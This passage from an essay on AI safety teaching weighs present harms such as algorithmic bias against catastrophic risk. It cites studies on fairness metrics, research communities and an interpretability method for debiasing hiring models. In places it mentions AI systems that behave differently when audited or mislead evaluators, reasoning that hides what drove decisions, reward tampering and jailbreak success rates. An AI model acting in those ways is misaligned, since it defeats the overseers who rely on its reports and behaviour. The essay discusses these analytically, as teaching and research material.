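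Gabriel and Ghazavi accommodate that argument by calling such bias "social value misalignment". They want AI systems to follow principles widely endorsed by the people the systems affect. On that view, injustice belongs in the first row of the table, under the intended goal. An instructor who accepts this view has to discuss politics as well as engineering. The concept doesn't explain why some patients had less access, but Benjamin's two-page commentary does, and it is short enough to assign with the study.

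### More of the same

The example could also mislead students. If they learn that misalignment means a badly chosen target, and that a better target removed most of the bias, they may conclude that losing control of AI is a bigger version of a problem statisticians know how to fix. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that social and catastrophic harms are continuous could encourage the same conclusion if instructors don't explain the claim's limits.

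One way to prevent this is to change the hospital case one step at a time. The instructor could first ask what the researchers would have done if the software had detected their audit and given fairer scores while it lasted. The second change could be that nobody can measure illness independently, which leaves no better target to switch to. The third could be that the first serious error is irreversible. Students would see which of the researchers' methods stop working at each step, and why safety researchers look for others.

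The hospital case persuades people because it happened, and each change in this reply replaces some of the evidence with supposition. A sceptical student may accept the real case but reject the imagined version. The instructor would then need separate evidence that AI systems can recognise tests or mislead their evaluators, such as the experiments by Wen and colleagues on Henderson's reading list. Although the biased algorithm can show that student what misalignment is, it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

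## The case for putting present harms first

Some critics would side with that sceptical student. They think a course should start with documented harms, and that opening with speculative catastrophe teaches the wrong priorities.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), collects similar criticisms. They report that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy.

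Critics also object that the people who set the agenda are rarely those harmed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy parties in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It cites Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models arrived.

Another reason is that people can act on present harms now. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) wrote that biased systems already influence court risk assessments, organ allocation and medical triage. The risks that worried this expert most "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs".

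The point about power is true, but it also applies to most other AI risks. The experts in that survey rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of its 24 risks, and gave the people affected little responsibility for fixing most of them. By that measure, someone who would die from an AI-designed pathogen is as powerless as someone a hiring tool rejects. Discrimination differs because it harms some groups more than others, and the survey's broad category of "affected stakeholders" hides that difference.

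### More time or a different name

Critics who want present harms put first may be asking for more class time on those harms, or for teachers to stop using "AI safety" to mean only the prevention of catastrophe. An instructor can grant either request without the other.

A course's name is easy to change. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) already used a more exact label in its title. An instructor who called a course "AI existential safety" would answer the complaint about the name without changing the schedule. Another instructor could add three weeks on bias to a course called "AI safety" and still tell students that the real safety problems start in week four. That would meet the demand for time but not the complaint about the name.

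The complaint about the name sounds like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, but it doesn't require a single field. A critic could accept two fields and two courses, as long as neither had exclusive use of the word "safety".

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts might respond badly to a pandemic. This argument for spending more course time on present harms should appeal even to people who worry mainly about extinction. As a self-described first step, the paper leaves estimates of likelihood to later work, so an instructor can't use it to decide how many hours the connection deserves. The argument is also stronger for some present harms than others, because the route from disinformation to catastrophe is much easier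 to see than the route from a biased lending model.

### The distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues took that editorial, along with interviews and blog posts, and reconstructed the reasoning behind it:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems.
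2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More money could also pay for work on present harms.

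Executives are prominent in policy debates, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. Tobacco and energy executives became influential by playing risks down, which suggests that influence depends more on wealth and existing power than on warning of catastrophe.

The evidence for the other two effects is weaker still. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. A company trying to keep attention on the distant future is unlikely to have done that. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

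Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, particularly its claims about causes. They accept that some distraction may occur, and that the two kinds of risk can require different work. Removing bias and toxicity from a dataset, for example, might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Their example of Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, helps their case more than they say. He also argued that current problems deserve full attention. If a senior executive at an AI company makes the distraction argument, talk of extinction can't be serving the whole industry's interests.

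But their evidence has weaknesses. To show the overall trend, they rely on a 2023 blog post that looked at Google searches and funding for AI ethics organisations. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Readers should also know that one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, although this doesn't make the analysis wrong.

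The critics can also point to the official *International AI Safety Report*, which dropped its sections on bias and privacy in 2026. Its writers had to choose what to cover in one document, so they are a closer comparison for an instructor than a governor is.

### What headlines about extinction did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the psychological part of the argument. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

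In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so the groups would see different content in the same tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, the likelihood of that harm within ten years, or the size of its impact if it happened. Only Study 3 used all three measures. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests.

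| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

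The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of those effects existed, 69 uncorrected tests at that threshold would produce three or four false positives on average. Study 3 repeated the question and found a small rise. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a slight fall is still possible, but one as large as Study 2's is unlikely.

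Hoes told the University of Zurich that debate about the distant future doesn't automatically make people less alert to current problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments to support the broader claim that this kind of distraction is rare. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

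People can care about both present harms and catastrophic risk, but a term has a fixed number of hours. To add a session on bias to his 13-session Harvard course, Barak would have to drop or shorten something else. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, but a course should also teach knowledge and skills. Barak's students might finish the existing course as worried about discrimination as they were at the start, and still not know how to compare false positive rates or spot a bad proxy.

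The experiments were also very brief, and five headlines from a stranger are a much weaker signal than 12 weeks of lectures, reading and grades from a professor. A whole course on catastrophe might lower students' concern about present harms or make them more alert to every way AI can fail.

However, limited course time doesn't by itself prove the critics right, because they still have to show that an hour is better spent on present harms. A session on catastrophe displaces one on discrimination only if the instructor would otherwise have taught discrimination, and many would have added more interpretability. Displacement also works in the other direction, and one commenter feared that short-term harms would push out extreme ones.

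One finding slightly weakens the case for putting present harms first. If people already think these harms are more likely than catastrophic ones, students may not need a course to persuade them that AI discriminates, though they would still need one to learn what to do about it.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

One way to judge the value of an hour of course time is to ask which harms are likely to be worst. Saeri and colleagues did this with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and had 272 participants from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

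For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years if nobody added new safeguards. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. Everyone then saw the full list of 24 and chose up to three that concerned them most.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Experts who put it in their top three |
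|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside top five |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside top five | – | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Outside top five | – | 21.6% |
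| Discrimination | Outside top five | – | Outside top five |
| Loss of privacy | Outside top five | – | Outside top five |
| Misalignment | Outside top five | About 17% | Outside top five |

"False information" means errors that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. The study treats deliberate disinformation as a separate risk and groups it with malicious surveillance, which most people would consider a privacy issue. That combined category ranks third among the top concerns.

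The results don't support either side's ideal syllabus. Discrimination and misalignment are both absent from the two top fives. Misalignment is the main subject of most safety courses, although "dangerous capabilities" covers some of the same danger. Three of the risks in the top fives concern what people believe, a subject missing from nearly all the session titles in the five safety courses.

The experts didn't agree much about their top concerns either. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8%. The study also separates "unfair discrimination" from "unequal performance across groups", which may have split the votes of experts who care about fairness.

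The severity ranking also depends on how the researchers compared different kinds of harm. In the definitions MIT FutureTech published with the data, "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" counts as substantial harm, the same level as 1 to 99 deaths. Discrimination counts as catastrophic only if it amounts to systemic oppression on a global scale. The equivalent for privacy is a total surveillance state. Someone who thinks institutional discrimination against millions of people is worse than a few dozen deaths could accept every forecast in the study and still rank the risks differently.

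Financial losses alone can also make a risk catastrophic, because experts had to use the highest level that applied, and a loss of $100 billion is catastrophic on this scale. One participant thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with modest safeguards, and at that rate the losses would reach the threshold in five years. "Catastrophic" in this study therefore covers far more than extinction, and this broad meaning applies to the finding that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level.

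Another participant asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors use a statistical estimate of kidney function, and some versions overstate it for certain groups of patients, which can keep them off the transplant list. The participant suggested that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, it is unclear how many of those deaths to blame on the estimate.

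Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Different groups of specialists also rated different risks. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the exact order means very little.

### Whether class time should follow a ranking

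The same survey can justify quite different courses. An instructor who divided time among the five risks with the highest mean severity, in proportion to that severity, would give each almost the same amount. Dividing it in proportion to the chance of catastrophe would give dangerous capabilities about 1.7 times as much time as false information.

It also leaves out whether people can reduce each risk, which matters to the critics. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate risk that is easy to fix might call for a different response from a severe one that nobody can reduce. They didn't ask the experts about this directly, but they did ask them to imagine that governments and companies had adopted cost-effective safeguards. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to about 12%, one of the largest drops. The experts evidently thought that action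 could reduce more than present harms, though the highest estimates also had the most room to fall.

For a teacher, how much students can learn in an hour matters at least as much as how severe a risk is. Competitive dynamics ties for first in severity, but a computer science class might learn more from an hour spent auditing a dataset. Ease of teaching can also mislead teachers about which risks matter most. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes a researcher who said that the stories in popular books on superintelligence make it very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. A fairness exercise with a clean dataset and a known answer could also get too much time because it is easy to teach.

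A global ranking also can't account for what else a university teaches. Discrimination could deserve three weeks if no other course covers it, but only one session if another course covers it well.

Disagreement among experts about catastrophe can be a reason to teach it rather than to give it less time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about current facts.

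The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today, and neither would accept human extinction. They disagree about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues don't judge who is right. But in class, students can practise finding the premise an argument depends on, a skill that one-sided reading won't teach.

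That gives an instructor a reason to teach a present harm first, even in a course mostly about catastrophe. Students could start with the hospital software, where they can check each premise against published data, and then try to check the premises of a forecast.

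## Whether fairness and catastrophic-risk research share methods

A course can sensibly move from the hospital software to a forecast if students can apply something from the first to the second. Instructors who leave fairness out for the sake of coherence doubt that they can, because controlling very capable AI raises problems that biased lending does not. Three large studies since late 2025 have compared the two bodies of research and found little contact between the two communities, but researchers can use the same method without citing or meeting one another.

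### Papers that ignore the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended the collection from their earlier review with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

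A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields, from 1 for a paper that never mentions the other field to 4 for one that is mainly about it. Integration measures how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes of engagement.

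| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Typical paper | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Covers both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |

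Of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available, 95.4% were classed as disengaged. The model that scored them was instructed that using the other field's concepts, methods or topics "is NOT engagement by itself". An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback therefore scores 1 for engagement unless it also discusses AI safety as a field. Combining a fairness metric with a technique for making models robust doesn't earn a high integration score either. Because a paper could borrow all its methods from the other field and still count as disengaged, the 95.4% reflects how seldom researchers discuss the divide. It provides very little evidence about whether they share tools, so it is not strong support for separate courses.

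The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. The true number of bridging papers could easily differ from 59, but the count would have to be far too low for bridging to be common.

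Their comparison of research topics is more useful to a teacher. Both fields study models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to, systems that fail when the data change, and weak governance, but usually with different concerns. An ethics researcher wants a rejected applicant to get an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher wants to understand the model well enough to monitor and control it. When the data change, the ethics researcher worries that a fair system will become unfair, and the safety researcher worries that a reliable system will stop working. The fields also share some techniques, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a decision.

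Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study algorithmic management of workers, personal data taken without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. They also involve affected people in design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study agents that tamper with their own reward signals, improve themselves or collude with one another. These safety topics are close to the core of a course on controlling advanced AI, so the coherence argument rests on a real difference in subject matter.

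### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Yet among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% were purely safety authors, and 22% were purely ethics authors.

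The labels explain part of this. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They called a paper pure if all its matches came from one list, and they classified each author by adding up the matches from all of that author's papers. Someone who has written one paper on gender bias and another on jailbreaking is therefore a mixed author, even though neither paper is mixed. Such a researcher may be capable of teaching both subjects.

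The 83.1% is harder to reconcile with so many mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller define it as the share of links that join two safety authors or two ethics authors, and it could hardly be so high if half the people in the network were neither. They also report that 73.5% of links involving a safety author stay inside safety, and 68.2% of links involving an ethics author stay inside ethics. All three figures fit exactly if there are only two groups, with 46.9% of links inside safety, 36.2% inside ethics and 16.9% between them. So Roytburg and Miller probably either left out the mixed authors, who are the people most likely to connect the communities, or assigned each of them to a side, which counts some of them as insiders.

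If researchers had no preference for collaborating within their own group, two groups with those shares of the links would still have about 51% of their collaborations inside a group. The separation is real, but the baseline for the 83.1% figure is 51%, not zero.

Another of their measures makes the divide look even smaller. They counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The ethics community is itself loosely connected, perhaps because it draws on so many disciplines.

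Co-authorship is good evidence about hiring, funding, friendships and conferences, but poor evidence about whether two fields share ideas. Economists and epidemiologists both use regression but seldom write papers together, and co-authors may contribute unrelated parts of a paper. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, that is a reason for a course to bring the subjects together.

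Keywords have a different weakness, which is that they match vocabulary even when the methods overlap. "Red teaming" is on the safety list and "algorithmic audit" is on the ethics list, although both can mean probing a system for faults before it harms someone. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which hardly identify a field. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, but the split between the communities still depended on the keywords.

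### The methods each field uses

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of methods. It used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Automated metrics were the most common method in both fields, appearing in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. But safety papers more often analysed the inside of a model (38% against 2%) or designed attacks (21% against 4%). Ethics papers were about ten times as likely to study people (11% against 1%) or audit a system (5% against 0.4%).

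This supports the coherence argument better than either count of who talks to whom does. A student trained only in safety would probably never interview anyone a system had harmed, and one trained only in ethics would probably never examine a model's internals.

Some of the gap, however, follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro count interpretability research on highly capable systems as safety and most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They put explanations of narrower models in a third category, which the comparison omits. The 2% of ethics papers that look inside models still amount to more than 90 papers, and the method could be rare in ethics simply because few people there have learned it.

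Like the 2025 review of 383 safety papers, the study found little research on catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much work on those subjects appears as preprints, which the study didn't cover, but the safety papers at the main conferences are mostly about general tools for understanding, attacking and training models.

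Silva and Oduro point to papers showing that safeguards such as hate-speech classifiers, methods for removing toxic language, and alignment training can disadvantage Black users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers published these findings as ethics work. A student who learns to build such a safeguard in a safety course may never hear about its side effects, because they are covered in the ethics course.

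### An interpretability method applied to hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a safety method, interpretability, to a fairness problem. They had language models decide which job applicants to interview, using real résumés from information technology. They changed details such as the name to signal a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

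In a bare setting, the instructions almost eliminated the differences between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The bias was also hard to predict. When three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the racial bias that Meta's company description had produced disappeared, but it returned when the employer became more selective.

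Since instructions had failed, they changed the models from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks fed each model a separate set of artificial texts, some signalling one group and some the other, and averaged the activations for each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction along which the model appears to encode race, and they found another for gender in the same way. As the model read a résumé, they shifted its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two averages and left everything else alone. If *v* is an activation, *u* the direction (with length one) and *b* the midpoint, the edited activation is

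*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose texts about White applicants average 2 along the race direction and texts about Black applicants average 6, so the midpoint is 4. A résumé that scores 2.5 and another that scores 5.5 both move to 4, and the model can no longer use that difference to choose between them.

They tried the edit on four models with openly available weights. It usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, with small drops for most of the models. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, in a comparison of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory. This is encouraging because the directions came from different texts with more obvious signals.

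An instructor with a session on interpretability, as Barak had at Harvard, could teach the technique with this example instead of a less familiar one. Other researchers have used closely related edits to stop a model from refusing requests. Students would learn the same steps and could check the result by counting interviews.

The experiment is also relevant to oversight. Many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps leave out what drove the answer, among the concerns mostly confined to safety, but hiring is a good test of it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. They found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning or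 in the other models' explanations.

That complete silence seems not to be typical. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unstated biases and ran it on seven models making decisions about jobs, loans and university places. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote paired versions of each application. A statistical test then picked out attributes that changed decisions although the model cited them in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. The search found race and gender again, along with influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as how formally an applicant wrote. In one case, a sentence linking a loan applicant to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approvals by 3.7 points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. For many other attributes,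 the models did cite the influence. Reading a model's reasoning therefore catches only some bias, and a safety instructor would want students to draw roughly the same conclusion about monitoring in general.

The method is harder to apply to advanced AI than the lesson is. Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes to remove, had labelled examples of both groups, and could measure success independently. Someone looking for a hidden goal in a system more capable than its overseers might have none of those advantages. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in commercial models but not repair it. The two fields can share a technique, so an instructor can't justify excluding fairness by saying that its tools are different. But the hardest cases in catastrophic-risk research have no counterpart in fairness research, so the instructor can still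 say that fairness doesn't prepare students for the hardest part of the course.

The experiment also assumed one idea of fairness, that the same résumé should get the same decision whatever the applicant's race. Some people would defend a small preference for Black applicants as a correction for disadvantages earlier in life. The edit can't settle that disagreement, because Karvonen and Marks had to decide what counted as fair before they could make it.

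### A conflict that better software cannot remove

Mathematics can show the limits of technical methods more precisely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the formula behind the earlier example of court software. Counting the labels shows why the formula holds. As before, *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, the share of high-risk labels that are correct. FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders the software misses, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders it labels high-risk.

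The software correctly labels *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. Since a share PPV of all labels is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Wrong labels therefore make up *p*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. They all fall on people who don't reoffend, who are 1 − *p* of the group, so dividing by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

These steps do not depend on how the software works. Suppose it has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

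| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 390 | 234 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 650 | 390 |
| People wrongly labelled high-risk | 260 | 156 |
| People who don't reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.19 |

A court that wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. It could keep the precision at 0.6 and lower group A's false positive rate to 0.19, but the software would then miss 72% of group A's reoffenders. Or it could accept group A's error rates in group B. The software would then label 598 people in group B high-risk, and only 39% of them would reoffend, compared with 60% of those labeled high-risk in group A. A judge would therefore need to know a defendant's group to interpret the label.

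Better prediction reduces the gap in false positive rates but doesn't eliminate it. With a precision of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 0.10 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 6, and far fewer people are harmed. But the rate in group A is still 7/3 of the rate in group B, because the ratio depends only on the base rates when precision and the false negative rate are equal across groups. The disparity disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) mentions the other exception, a perfect predictor, which would have no false positives in any group.

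The conflict was behind a real dispute over COMPAS, a program that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The program's developer replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, because the groups reoffended at different rates. In Chouldechova's reanalysis of data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With those rates, if the label had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

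Some philosophers and statisticians think ProPublica chose the wrong measure. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses the example of predicting who is tall from the length of their stride. More men than women are tall, so among people who aren't tall, an accurate predictor will wrongly call a larger share of the men tall. Yet a given prediction is no more likely to be wrong for a man than for a woman. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that a group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being better off. If more low-risk people enter the group and the court releases them all, the rate falls even though the court wrongly detains as many people as before. A court can also lower the rate by making its predictions for one group worse, but then some of the people it detains are "simply unlucky".

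These are strong objections to using false positive rates as the only test. They are less convincing to someone in group A who would not reoffend but has a 43% chance of being labeled high-risk, compared with 19% for a similar person in group B. The base rates may also be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, works through the same two base rates and notes that arrest data show gaps of this kind between heavily and lightly policed communities. If the police catch more of group A's offenders, recorded reoffending is a biased proxy, and equal precision measured against it is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

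The textbook also shows the drawbacks of a compromise. When the software labels everyone whose estimated risk is above 50% as high-risk, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B to 30% raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and makes the false negative rates nearly equal too. But a person with a 40% risk would then count as high-risk in group B and not in group A. By the textbook's figures, precision in group B would fall to about 54%, compared with 73% in group A.

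Researchers can narrow the dispute by finding out how accurate the records are, how much harm detention does and how many crimes it prevents. Someone still has to decide how to divide the remaining errors between innocent defendants in each group and future victims, and an optimiser can only carry out that decision. Chouldechova makes this point early in the paper, calling fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

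### Whose values a model should follow

Developers of chatbots face a similar decision when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters think a joke about religion is harmless and 40% find it offensive. Hiring more raters would measure the split more accurately, and better training would make the chatbot predict their ratings more reliably, but neither would show whether the 60% should decide for everyone. Training the chatbot more on the average rating would make it side with the majority more consistently.

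This is also where the two fields most often meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with learning rewards from people, compared with roughly 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. These bridging papers typically apply a safety method to the question of whose values a system should have. The confrontational papers address the same question, and some express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks and unusual inputs, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Researchers who address the other field directly prefer to argue about values and governance, even though technical work like the hiring experiment may be easier to share.

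The comparison with fairness metrics isn't perfect. A chatbot can tell the joke to one user and withhold it from another, whereas a court that sets different thresholds for different groups treats people with the same risk differently. Personal settings stop helping once an answer affects someone else, as when a user wants help spreading a rumour about a neighbour. People may also change their minds about a joke after discussing it, but discussion won't change the arithmetic of fairness metrics.

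Some alignment problems, such as raters being unable to check an answer, would remain even if everyone agreed on values. Henderson's Princeton session on oversight covered both these problems and disagreements about values. The table of 2,400 defendants would suit the part about values and take perhaps 20 minutes to teach, but it would be a digression in a course that deals only with oversight.

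## Where present-day misuse, disinformation and privacy fit

Four of the five safety courses compared earlier have a session on misuse or attacks, and none has one on discrimination, although both are present-day harms.

### Why jailbreaks get a session

Classes on jailbreaks usually measure the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model ends up answering. Students can use it to compare two defences in an afternoon. In his introduction to the Harvard course, on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak repeated the saying that you can't improve what you don't measure, and added that AI researchers have generally improved whatever they could measure. Jailbreaking suits a course built on that idea because it has ready-made benchmarks.

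Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because fairness has many metrics too. People disagree about which fairness metric a court should meet, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a stranger build a bomb, so the instructor can treat the list of forbidden requests as settled and teach the engineering.

The presence of an attacker also makes the problem resemble computer security, which many computer scientists already know how to teach. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar wordings tend to fail together and attackers learn from their failures, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chance of success. By contrast, a lender that wrongly rejects 1% of good applicants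 harms about 1% of them, and nobody is searching for the cases where its software fails.

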